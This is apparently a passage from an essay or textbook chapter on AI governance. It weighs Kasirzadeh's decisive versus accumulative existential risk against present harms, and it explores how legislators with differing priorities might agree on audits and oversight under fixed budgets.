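The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilization. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't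 recover.

She illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and a healthier society might have survived the blackout.

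If she is right, work on present harms can also reduce existential risk. Suppose such a collapse has a 1% chance of happening and would kill everyone, and the rival project would remove a hundred-thousandth of that risk. The project would then save 0.01 × 0.00001 × 8.2 billion, or 820, expected lives on top of the 1,000 it already saves. If it removed only a ten-millionth of the risk, it would add about eight. Protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks might have the larger effect, but enforcing a novelist's copyright probably wouldn't.

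This argument gives some present harms extra importance, but it makes their priority depend on probabilities again. Ruth may doubt a long chain of events ending in collapse, just as she doubts one ending in a robot takeover. Omar will notice that Kasirzadeh considers accumulative risks harder to model mathematically than decisive ones. Lena may welcome the support but reject the reasoning, since an innocent prisoner deserves to go free even if his arrest brings civilization no closer to collapse.

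Critics also doubt that the harms would keep accumulating. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback loops that make things worse, although people protest, organize and change their minds. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, but she thinks society's ability to correct itself would shrink. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests one reason correction might come late. Harms such as the gradual loss of privacy can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule, so people may have nothing definite to protest against.

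Another objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid spread. But most societies recovered from Covid, so the pandemic also shows that a global shock need not do permanent damage. Narayanan and Kapoor share many of her concerns about inequality and the loss of trust, and think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

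Even on Kasirzadeh's view, the legislature has to decide how to divide money and staff between two measures. She recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of bodies monitoring different sectors to prevent an accumulative one.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

Ruth, Omar and Lena may be able to pass a law without settling any of this. They might even get support for it from Tom, a colleague who shares Hubinger's fears and wants to put extinction first. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This suits urgent practical problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was reached this way.

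Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements on AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on technology that manipulates citizens. Lena might want the limits on manipulation because an agency is using AI to control welfare claimants, while Tom might want them because a future government could use AI to make its power permanent.

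Brauner and Chan, who had both helped with the May 2023 extinction statement, offered a more concrete list that August:

- democratic oversight of the computing power and data used to build AI;
- independent audits of AI companies;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- less company spending on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and research into its social effects, along with more public funding for outside researchers.

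They argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes them to release it too soon. The four members could agree on audits, for example. Ruth wants auditors to catch ordinary failures, Omar wants the evidence audits produce, Lena wants victims to be able to prove who harmed them, and Tom wants to know whether an AI could escape.

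Opponents have reached this kind of agreement in practice. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* jointly with the *AI 2027* team, although the two groups expect very different futures. AI Futures Project had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" because both groups wanted transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

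Researchers rarely cooperate like this. In a March 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to classify how 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as bridging the two fields. Disengagement needn't mean hostility, since someone writing about a technical flaw may have no reason to discuss the dispute. Roytburg and Miller found in *Mind the Gap!* (2025) that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields, so cooperation depends on a small number of people.

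Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose starting with shared problems instead of trying to reconcile the two communities or their philosophies. They identify five:

1. what tests of an AI can actually prove;
2. how one safeguard can undermine another;
3. how to govern open models;
4. whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe together;
5. how the public can oversee companies racing each other.

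The second problem includes the biased filter that Lena opposed. If researchers measured both how well the filter protects against viruses and how it affects dialect speakers, they might find a version that Lena and Tom could accept.

### Where the agreement breaks down

Stix and Maas warn that an agreement may be too vague to achieve anything. For example, all four members could endorse "responsible AI" and then vote for incompatible laws. Stix and Maas also call such agreements brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons may not anticipate their next disagreement.

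A fixed budget can expose that disagreement immediately. Suppose the members create an audit office with $20 million and enough staff for ten thorough investigations a year. Lena wants to investigate welfare algorithms, and Tom wants to investigate the most powerful new models. They agreed that audits were good but disagreed on what to audit. That leaves $80 million of the original $100 million, and Brauner and Chan's list doesn't cover how to divide it between preventing extinction and reducing social harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave aside cases in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

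Political time can be even scarcer. Stix and Maas sensibly advise researchers not to treat policymakers' attention as something one side can gain only if the other loses it, because public quarrels may make experts look like rival interest groups. But a legislature with time for one AI bill a year has to choose. After passing the audit law, it might have to decide between a law against deepfakes and a licensing system for the most powerful models. Ruth, Omar and Lena would outvote Tom and pass the deepfake law. If the auditors then found convincing evidence that the risk of extinction was 10%, Ruth and Omar could join Tom the following year to outvote Lena and pass the licensing system.
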